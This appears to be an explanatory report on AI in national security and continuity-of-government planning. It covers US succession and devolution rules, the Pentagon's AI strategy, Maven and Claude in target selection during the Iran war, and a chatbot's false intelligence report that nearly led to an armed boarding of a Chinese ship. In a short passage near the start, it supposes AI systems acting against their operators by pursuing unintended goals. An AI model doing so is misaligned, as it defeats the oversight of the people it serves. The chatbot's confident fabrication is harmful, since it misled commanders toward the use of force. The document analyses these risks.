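# Catastrophic risks of AI in national security and continuity-of-government planning

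## What is continuity-of-government planning, and where can AI enter the chain of command?

Continuity of government is the set of plans and powers by which a state keeps its constitutional leadership and essential functions working through a catastrophe, such as a nuclear strike on the capital or an epidemic that puts most of a legislature in hospital. Planners decide in advance who takes over from a dead president or minister, where the survivors will work and how they will reach the armed forces. They also have to decide how temporary authority returns to those who normally hold it. During the Cold War, governments treated this planning as closely related to civil defence, and much of the vocabulary comes from that period.

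Artificial intelligence (AI) enters this subject through the chain of command, the line of authority for orders to use force. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use AI to sort information and draft advice for people in that chain. In a grave crisis, the same few officials would depend on both the chain of command and the continuity plans at once, with very little time to check anything. Hardly any published work connects AI in the chain of command with continuity planning, so discussion of the combination relies heavily on inference.

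Catastrophe here means death on the scale of a major war or the lasting loss of self-government. A mistaken air strike would count only if it set off such a war. A people has lost self-government when it can no longer remove or correct its rulers through elections, courts or any other lawful means, and has no real prospect of recovering that power. American continuity policy uses a narrower term, "catastrophic emergency". The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the working rules for continuity in the US executive branch, and the definition in its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) requires "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage or disruption". A seizure of power that killed nobody and left every office running might not meet that definition.

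AI could contribute to a catastrophe in four ways. A state could start or widen a war because its officials trusted a wrong AI assessment, or because automated forces reacted to one another faster than people could restrain them. A leader or small group could use AI to take or keep power without the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation rulers have always needed. AI systems could act against their operators, pursuing goals nobody intended them to have. And a government could come to depend so heavily on automated decisions that nobody has the knowledge or means to correct them when they go wrong.

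### From the sensor to the order

A hypothetical case shows where the software is used in the chain of command. A satellite photographs several long vehicles leaving a garrison in a border region. They may be missile launchers heading to a firing position or just lorries.

The satellite's operators receive far more images than people can look at, so AI software filters them, scoring each image and passing on the ones most likely to matter. Images with low scores go into an archive, where probably nobody ever opens them. If a score is wrong, the mistake is hard to notice from further up the chain because nobody there knows there was anything to see.

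AI next informs the analyst who examines the remaining images. A recognition model labels the vehicles as launchers with 87 per cent confidence. A language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text, summarises a week of intercepted messages from the garrison. The analyst weighs these outputs against other evidence and writes the assessment "probable launchers, moving to firing positions". Officials further up the chain of command may or may not see the 87 per cent figure alongside it.

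When the regional commander wants to know what can be done, planning software can match the vehicles with the aircraft and missiles in range, estimate how long the chance to strike will last, and rank the options. At this stage, AI is recommending actions. A commander can easily reject the top option, but it is harder to think of one that the software left out.

A strike on another state's forces needs political authority. In the United States, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a type of operation. Before deciding, the president reads a page or two and listens to advisers. AI may already have chosen the images, identified the vehicles in them and ranked the options, even if no AI system is used in the meeting itself.

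If the president agrees, the order goes back down with codes that let the receiving unit confirm it is genuine, and a crew launches a weapon. AI can act at this last stage. A missile may select its own aim point among the vehicles. An AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps) could reroute the tanker aircraft or send the unit's instructions itself.

Lawyers and engineers usually divide this sequence into decision support and execution. A decision-support system gives assessments, options or recommendations to a person who decides, while an execution system carries out the act. The distinction is sound for assigning responsibility, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. A mislabelled convoy of lorries, for example, could lead to a war through the actions of five conscientious people, with no autonomous weapon involved.

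### Approving and intervening

When a system does act, much depends on what the person overseeing it can do. A system with a human in the loop cannot take a given action until a person approves it, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and may step in.

Requiring a person's approval and giving them only a veto can look alike on a screen, but the two arrangements have different results when the person does nothing. If an air-defence operator is asleep, cut off or dead, a battery that needs approval will not fire, while one that the operator can only veto will. A veto is also limited by time. If a battery detects, selects and fires in eight seconds, its supervisor has at most eight seconds to notice the warning, understand it and reach the switch. When software wrongly freezes a bank account, a supervisor can undo the damage the next morning, but nobody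 can recall an interceptor that has hit an airliner. Approval has weaknesses too. An officer who approves dozens of recommendations an hour, with no means of checking them, is formally in the loop but contributes little judgement.

American policy on this point is changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists among its aims that systems in the field be "robust, steerable, controllable" and keep clear lines of accountability. A system with a human on the loop could fit that wording, as could one with a human in the loop. A legal briefing on Mondaq said the Pentagon would soon revise its main policy on autonomous weapons, perhaps radically.

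A person can also approve an action long before it happens. Pre-delegation is authority given in advance to act without a further order if stated conditions are met. For example, a captain may be authorized to fire on any hostile aircraft inside a set distance. The superior who granted that authority decided from a description of a situation, before the situation arose. The outcome then depends on who or what judges whether the description fits. If software both makes that judgement and fires, the only human approval may have been given months earlier.

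### How the United States plans for continuity

The United States has published more about its continuity arrangements than most countries. FEMA's directive applies to federal departments and agencies, the intelligence community and the Postal Service. FEMA also publishes the non-binding *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018, updated in 2024) for states, tribes, companies and charities.

In continuity planning, each agency first identifies its mission essential functions, the tasks it cannot put off even in a disruption. Some of these must run without a break because they support the eight national essential functions, which include preserving constitutional government, providing visible leadership and defending the country. For each task, the agency maps the staff, equipment, information and sites it depends on and looks for any single failure that would stop the task. It can then spread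 the work over several places in ordinary times, harden its existing resources, relocate its staff, or transfer the work to others.

Succession is the legal order in which others take over an office whose holder is dead, missing or unable to act. For the presidency, the Constitution puts the vice president first, and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 continues with the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. FEMA requires agencies to have written orders of succession that list at least three positions, not individuals, for each leading post. The heads of the agencies with the heaviest continuity duties must, where possible, include a successor who works far from headquarters, so that one attack cannot kill everyone on the list.

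A delegation of authority does something narrower. The successor takes the post, whereas the delegate receives a particular power, such as committing funds, and may never hold the post at all. FEMA wants each delegation to state in writing:

- what the official may do, and within what limits
- whether the official may pass the power on
- which circumstances bring the delegation into effect, and which end it

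These papers matter most to the people who receive orders. An officer or civil servant who gets an extraordinary order from someone they don't know needs a way to tell whether that person has the right to give it.

Devolution goes further than either and moves an organisation's authority and work to other people at another site. In the American scheme, an agency has one team that can relocate from headquarters and a second team, already living and working at a distance, that takes over if the first cannot function. Under FEMA's model letter of appointment, members of the relocating team must be performing essential functions within 12 hours of activation and may stay at the alternate site for up to 30 days. Some alternate sites are fully equipped and run around the clock. Others usually have telecommunications and computers but no staff, and sit unused until people arrive to switch the systems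 on. An employee's home can also serve as an alternate site. The sites need communications good enough for leaders to receive coordinated advice as well as send orders. An alternate site where a few staff must digest a lot of advice is an obvious place for a decision-support system, though this is an inference from the plans and FEMA does not propose it there.

In the circular, FEMA distinguishes between active triggers, where leaders decide to activate the continuity plan, and passive triggers, where leaders are out of reach and staff activate it because predetermined criteria have been met. For example, a distant office might take over if headquarters had been silent for a fixed number of hours. Passive triggers are a civilian form of pre-delegation. They confer no authority to use force, but they share a weakness with the captain's standing permission, since staff may be unable to tell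 whether the leaders are dead or a cable is broken.

Emergency powers expand what a government may do. They are separate from continuity plans, which determine who runs the government, although the same officials may act under both at once. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency to use powers that Congress has granted in many other statutes. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the president may veto.

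There has been a good deal of planning for the return to normal, most of it practical. FEMA calls this reconstitution and recommends a manager who has no other continuity role and starts work before any disaster. The steps in FEMA's circular cover buildings, records, staff and a review of what went wrong. Delegated authority returns under the clauses that end each delegation, which work only if the person holding the power agrees that the stated circumstances have arrived. Congress and the courts remain outside the president's command throughout. Under the official definition of "enduring constitutional government", the three branches cooperate and the president coordinates their effort "as a matter of comity", meaning out of courtesy between equals.

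### Which presidential directive is in force?

FEMA's rules are subordinate to a presidential directive, but it is hard to establish which one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy*, President George W. Bush issued a national continuity directive in May 2007. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 40 (PPD-40) followed in July 2016. FEMA's 2024 directive and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3020.26* (2024), the instruction for the military continuity programme, are both based on PPD-40.

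On 19 January 2025, his last full day in office, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 32, which has the same title as PPD-40, "National Continuity Policy". An executive order issued the same day refers to a Restricted Principals Committee described in the new memorandum. Two months later, in *Executive Order 14239* (2025), President Trump gave his national security adviser 180 days to review all national continuity policies and recommend changes. The four documents the order names for review include Memorandum 32 but not PPD-40, which suggests that the White House regarded the memorandum as the policy in force.

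The Department of Energy appears to treat PPD-40 as still in force. Its order *DOE O 150.1C*, dated 5 August 2026, lists PPD-40 among the mandatory documents "currently in circulation", though officials may have carried the line over from an older edition. Directives from earlier administrations stay in effect until a president rescinds or supersedes them, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in its list of these memoranda. Presidents need not publish them and often classify them, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, a page by the American privacy organisation EPIC. Memorandum 32 has probably replaced PPD-40 at least in part, but no public text confirms this.

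The continuity review was due by mid-September 2025, and no result is publicly known. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), a companion document due under the same order, came out in June 2026, about a year late. It calls for distributed command and control across the regions of the United States, so that the president can always carry out his constitutional duties, but it names no continuity directive. It describes AI as infrastructure to build and technology to adopt, with no stated role in continuity. The strategy also tells planners to quantify risk from realistic assessments and to avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". That advice is sensible for flood spending but fits continuity planning less well, because the events that justify a second seat of government are nearly all extreme and mostly without precedent.

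### Canada's thinner arrangements

Canada's Emergency Management Act of 2007 requires a minister to establish the arrangements for "continuity of constitutional government". *The Need for a Canadian Continuity of Government Policy*, a 2013 Canadian Forces College thesis by Lieutenant-Colonel J. W. Cunningham, found that neither the Act nor any subordinate legislation defined constitutional government, and that no government-wide doctrine set out what the minister should prepare. The thesis is more than a decade old, and the arrangements may have improved since.

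In one of his scenarios, an airliner crashes into Parliament during the Speech from the Throne and kills the prime minister, the governor general and most legislators. The chief justice replaces the governor general at once, because the letters patent for that office provide for it, but the cabinet and the two houses have no comparably quick remedy.

Cunningham compared several countries and derived five elements of a continuity programme (prevention, protection, succession, relocation and reconstitution) and six qualities by which to judge one (robustness, simplicity, clarity, immediacy, constitutionality and reversibility). Some of these qualities conflict. A plan that staff can execute at once, with no notice, gives anyone little chance to ask whether the order is constitutional. Most planning gives reversibility less attention than speed, but Cunningham thought it far from trivial, because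 if officials mishandle the return to normal, people may doubt the legitimacy of a branch of government long after the emergency has ended.

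## How much do military and government decisions already depend on AI?

Published American continuity policy describes no role for AI, but the armed forces that would carry it out now use AI every day. As of December 2026, the most common use is office work. Far fewer people use AI to find and rank targets, where an error can kill. The Pentagon has not yet carried out most of its plans for autonomous forces. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, and much of it comes from officials and companies with an interest in showing that the tools work.

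### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, received its current orders on AI on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI
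- Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it)
- Ender's Foundry, for AI-driven simulation
- Open Arsenal, which aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"
- Project Grant, on deterrence, which the memorandum describes only vaguely
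- GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models
- Enterprise Agents, for AI agents that do administrative work

Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behavior matches what its operators want.

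The projects' first demonstrations were due by July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), published in August, reports that the department missed that deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. So for most of the seven projects, the strategy shows only what the department intends to do. The main exception is GenAI.mil.

### Office work

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Under the strategy, the portal is meant to serve all three million civilian and military personnel, at every classification level.

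The number of users grew fast. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By late September, a senior official claimed that GenAI.mil had had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

User counts are a poor measure of dependence, however. The Department of War said on its AI website that more than 1.6 million people had used the portal in its first six months and had written "tens of millions of prompts". That is an average of roughly 12 to 60 prompts per person. Many of these people probably tried the portal a few times and went back to working as before, while a minority use it heavily. Rogelberg (2026) also noted in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that it was still unclear in June whether the work was any good.

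Some office work informs important decisions. Pentagon officials have said that staff use AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Legislators rely on such reports to oversee the armed forces and may have no other account to compare them with.

Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described two more examples in November. His team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, made for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The figures, published in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, come from Hetrick, whose team built the tools. They measure time saved but not how often the faster reports are wrong, which matters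 more if officials act on them in an emergency.

### Intelligence and planning

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, which was arriving faster than they could watch it. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, intercepted messages, radar signals and other data on one screen. All the combatant commands use it, and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Officials are also extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting.

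Staff could later use Maven to put questions in ordinary English to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was to summarise large amounts of intelligence reporting and pick out patterns in it faster than an analyst could.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has used AI to produce its first report written without a human analyst. An analyst who uses a model's summary can check it against other evidence before writing, but if a model writes the whole report, someone has to do that checking afterwards.

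For planning, Maven can respond to an observed threat by comparing the available aircraft and weapons, including practical details such as fuel, and presenting options to a commander, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Once the user has selected an aircraft or weapon, the user can order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Assessment, planning and the order to attack all take place in the same software. A commander who doubts Maven's identification of a target will have to look for contrary evidence outside the system, and may have little time to do so.

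### Targets in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. It was the first time the American military had used Claude in a large-scale war, unnamed sources told the *Washington Post*.

Accounts differ on how many targets the software proposed. News's *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays the *Post*'s report that Maven with Claude suggested "hundreds" of targets as planners prepared the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Kane and Chaudhry, also citing the *Post*, say it generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The lower figure is safer to use, because American forces also struck about 1,000 targets that day and the two numbers may have been confused in retelling.

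American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran. These included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officials confirmed that Maven helped plan and coordinate the campaign, and told Breaking Defense, in *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, that users had gone through 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day. These figures don't show how many of the targets AI found first, or how many it found that people would have missed.

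Claude may not have been the only language model involved. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* cites Pentagon officials as saying that Grok had a direct role. But the article is sensational in tone, and most other accounts of the war mention only Claude, so Grok's role remains uncertain.

By every official account, people still made the decisions to strike. A spokesman for Central Command, the headquarters running the war, told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. CBS's source called targeting "human-driven", and Anthropic's terms required people to make any decision on a military target. But the Pentagon was reportedly using AI even to evaluate whether strikes were legal, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York. If so, the person approving a strike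 could receive the target, its priority and an assessment of the strike's legality from software.

The amount of human judgement behind each target depends partly on how many people did the work. Target identification took about 2,000 intelligence analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and AI apparently helped to reduce that to about 20 in Iran, according to Tech Brew. After three weeks the Iran campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Split among 20 people, that is 15 to 25 targets each, or roughly half an hour to 50 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift. This estimate is crude, since other staff also review targets and planners may have studied many of the sites for years. Half an hour is long enough for a real check if the analyst has independent evidence, but much less useful if all the available evidence comes from Maven.

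The clearest sign of dependence came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's products, with six months to remove them, but the armed forces kept using Claude in the war. One of the *Post*'s sources said that if the company tried to cut off access, the administration could use legal powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, which reduces its dependence on any one company but not on language models.

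It is much harder to say whether AI improved the results. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Critics have blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths, and the strike on a school in Minab drew particular attention to the question. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI had reduced harm in an earlier campaign in Somalia.

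The speed of the strikes did not bring victory either. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In Feldstein's account, the software worked as intended by producing as many high-value targets as possible, but it was up to the people in charge to judge whether striking them would win the war.

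### Autonomous forces

The next step would be systems that act with less human direction. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and robotic systems across the armed forces. It would be a combatant command with "service-like authorities", which implies some control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. An interim effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Each service will also set up a component command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

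The command does not exist yet, and Congress has done little since October to bring it closer. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included such a command in its version of the annual defence bill by June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*), but the House would have to agree. The start-up money was to come from a separate budget bill, whose passage was already in doubt in late October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has since ruled out a $350 billion version, although he thought one with about $100 billion for defence had better prospects (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*).

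The Pentagon is pressing ahead with AUTOWARCOM, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes the command's support in the defence bill as weak. A memo published on 3 December sets milestones for establishing the command by October 2027 and calls for plans by early January to name a leader for the president to nominate.

The military's existing autonomous programmes do not depend on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Air Force and Navy are developing semi-autonomous drones to fly beside crewed fighters, and the military uses uncrewed vessels for surveillance in the Middle East, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. A drone that steers itself along a patrol route is autonomous in a much weaker sense than one that picks its own target. The Pentagon's policy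 on autonomous weapons governs what a weapon may do without a person's approval, and creating the command would not by itself change that policy.

### China, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom

The best public evidence for China comes from purchasing records. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 from Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies. The buyers wanted AI for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, described an experimental tool for intelligence and operational decisions, built on a language model from Meta. Chinese doctrine also describes future wars as "intelligentised",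 with AI helping commanders to decide. Any claim that Chinese commanders rely on AI today is an inference from this evidence, because a contract shows only what a unit wanted to buy, and the contracts in the Georgetown study predate the current generation of language models.

Russia's defence ministry created a department for AI in 2022, but more concrete evidence of Russia's military use of AI comes from weapons found in Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried a computer powerful enough to let it search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian intelligence is not a neutral source on Russian weapons, and parts recovered from a wreck cannot show how often the drone chose a target without an operator. Much less is known about AI in Russian headquarters, where claims of automated command come mainly from officials and doctrine.

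Israel has the longest public record of using AI to produce targets in bulk. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of its armed forces said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that the military had used one system to suggest buildings to bomb in Gaza and another, called Lavender, to mark individual people as suspected militants. The military replied that the systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently. The magazine and the military agree that the software helped to find targets but disagree about how carefully people checked them.

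The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage, judging by what it has published. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to link sensors, commanders and weapons, and ministers committed more than £1 billion to it. The British Army had tried out a smaller system, Asgard, in Estonia that spring. This plan and trial do not establish that British commanders depend on AI in operations. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that the spread of AI through ordinary defence software deserves more attention than its use in targeting. Staff who use a tool all day may stop questioning it.

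### Why governments adopt these tools

Governments rely on AI partly because they have more data than people can review. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, and no staff could read through them. Maven's first users had the same problem with drone footage. Leaving most of the data unexamined is also risky, because it may contain a warning.

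Speed matters most against moving targets. A missile launcher may stay in one place for less time than a headquarters needs to agree on a strike. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, claims that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. He has a commercial interest in that claim because Palantir sells software for this purpose, and the Iran war gives reason to doubt it.

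Officials also fear falling behind. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". When technologists called for a slowdown this autumn, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". A rival with better intelligence and faster planning could have a real advantage. But racing gives each side a reason to shorten its testing, and neither side can see how well the other's systems work, so a government could take a large risk to match a capability its rival does not have.

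Staff cuts add to the pressure to rely on AI. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, told a conference in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a voluntary resignation programme, and he presented GenAI.mil as a foundation for coping without them, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Such cuts are hard to reverse. If experienced staff leave and AI takes over their work, the department loses the people best able to notice its mistakes.

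### What is secret or unknown

The January strategy has classified annexes with further AI projects, so the seven public ones are only part of the programme. Nobody outside government knows how often Maven's suggestions in the Iran war were wrong or how often officers rejected them. If officers rejected a tenth of the suggestions for good reasons, that would show they were checking them, but almost no rejections could mean either that the system was very accurate or that the checks were weak. Only an independent review of the targets could determine which.

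It is also unclear who is responsible for making sure the systems are reliable. President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security makes assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry found that it neither assigns the work to an office nor directs money to it.

Governments keep their detailed continuity plans secret, so it is unknown whether any of them rely on AI. Some reliance seems likely in the United States, because every combatant command already uses Maven and officers who relocate in an emergency would presumably want the tools they use every day. An agency that has moved an essential function onto an AI system should have recorded that dependence, as FEMA requires. Backup is also harder because Maven replaces older systems. If an alternate site loses its connection to Maven, or the computing power to run it, the site may no longer have the older tools or enough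 people who remember how to use them.

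## How can a wrong machine assessment lead to the use of force?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American officers received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from an AI chatbot. By the time officials found the error, military aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the case public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article based on four unnamed sources.

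### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had produced intelligence reporting on the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst could have caught the mistake by checking the original reporting, but that check failed. It remains unclear whether the analyst had any idea that the answer was wrong, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

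CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Most retellings say the chatbot drew the secret material from government holdings, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied it. If the chatbot searched classified holdings directly, it was probably running on a government network, which may have led the analyst to trust it more. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

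Next, the analyst had AI write up the chatbot's answer as a formal report and circulated it. A supervisor or editor would normally be the next person able to stop a bad report, but nobody has said publicly whether one read this one. The report had the format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and began to plan an interception, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Apparently nobody asked what the report was based on until preparations were well advanced. All four of CNN's sources described the move to intercept. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already airborne, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military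 action against Chinese ship*.

Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in the report and called off the boarding. Nobody has explained what made them look. The rules may require a review of sources before any boarding, in which case the safeguard worked as intended, though late. It is also possible that the boarding was stopped only because a sceptical officer happened to be on duty and asked a question.

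### How close was it to a war?

The American government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told The Daily Beast, in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to rigorous verification of intelligence. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all took it from CNN, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

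One of the four sources said that the false report "almost started a war". Too little is public to test this judgement about what would have followed. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name and the exact date of the incident are still unpublished. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was.

An earlier case suggests that a false accusation against a Chinese ship need not lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than a negotiated inspection, because the crew might have resisted and a Chinese warship might have been near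 enough to help. Even so, leaders in Washington and Beijing would have had to make several more bad decisions before the two countries went to war.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

A language model builds its answer from likely sequences of words, and the result can read just as smoothly when no evidence supports it. Engineers call a confident falsehood of this kind a hallucination. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, or it may have drawn a bad inference from a real entry in the manifest. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food packers use. If an analyst asks whether the cargo could have a nuclear use, a model can correctly answer yes. If the analyst then asks for a summary, the model may leave out the "could" and describe the pumps as nuclear equipment.

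Reformatting makes such a slip harder to trace because it can remove a claim's provenance, the record of where the claim came from. American intelligence standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumption. An AI tool that rewrites a chatbot's answer in the house style can produce a document that appears to meet those standards even though nobody has checked the sources or separated evidence from assumption. The report on the ship probably did not make the chatbot's role obvious, since officials discovered it only on close inspection.

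An AI system can hide disagreement in the same way. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that uses the search for Osama bin Laden as an example. In 2011 President Obama's advisers looked at much the same evidence but gave him different estimates of how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad. The essay imagines an AI system merging those estimates into a single probability of 63.7 per cent. The figure would look more precise than the separate estimates but give the president less information, because he could no longer see who doubted the evidence or why.

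Time pressure weakens the remaining checks. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* reported that witnesses had told Congress, two days before CNN's story, that AI was shortening the time available to intervene in targeting and that human approval might not be enough to keep control. The content of a false report can also create urgency. A ship reported to be carrying nuclear components might reach port while an analyst rereads the manifest, so a more alarming mistake makes a stronger case for acting before anyone has checked it.

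An officer who doubts a report would usually look for a second one that agrees with it. This works only if the two reports come from different sources. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies produced many reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories, but most came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. AI could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because several agencies are likely to rely on the same few models, as the essay on HeadTopics warns.

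Suppose three agencies each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless cargo for a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If they all put the same material through the same model, that chance could be close to one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent systems fail for one shared reason. A commander who sees three matching reports cannot tell whether the assessments were independent unless each agency states in its report which tools it used.

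### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or a check would have shown it was wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested this tendency in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

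The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience of it were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This is a concern for a department that has just given chatbots to its whole workforce, because many new users will move from no experience to a little. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. That is only an impression, and age is a poor measure of knowledge of AI, but it suggests that familiarity with chatbots doesn't by itself make people careful.

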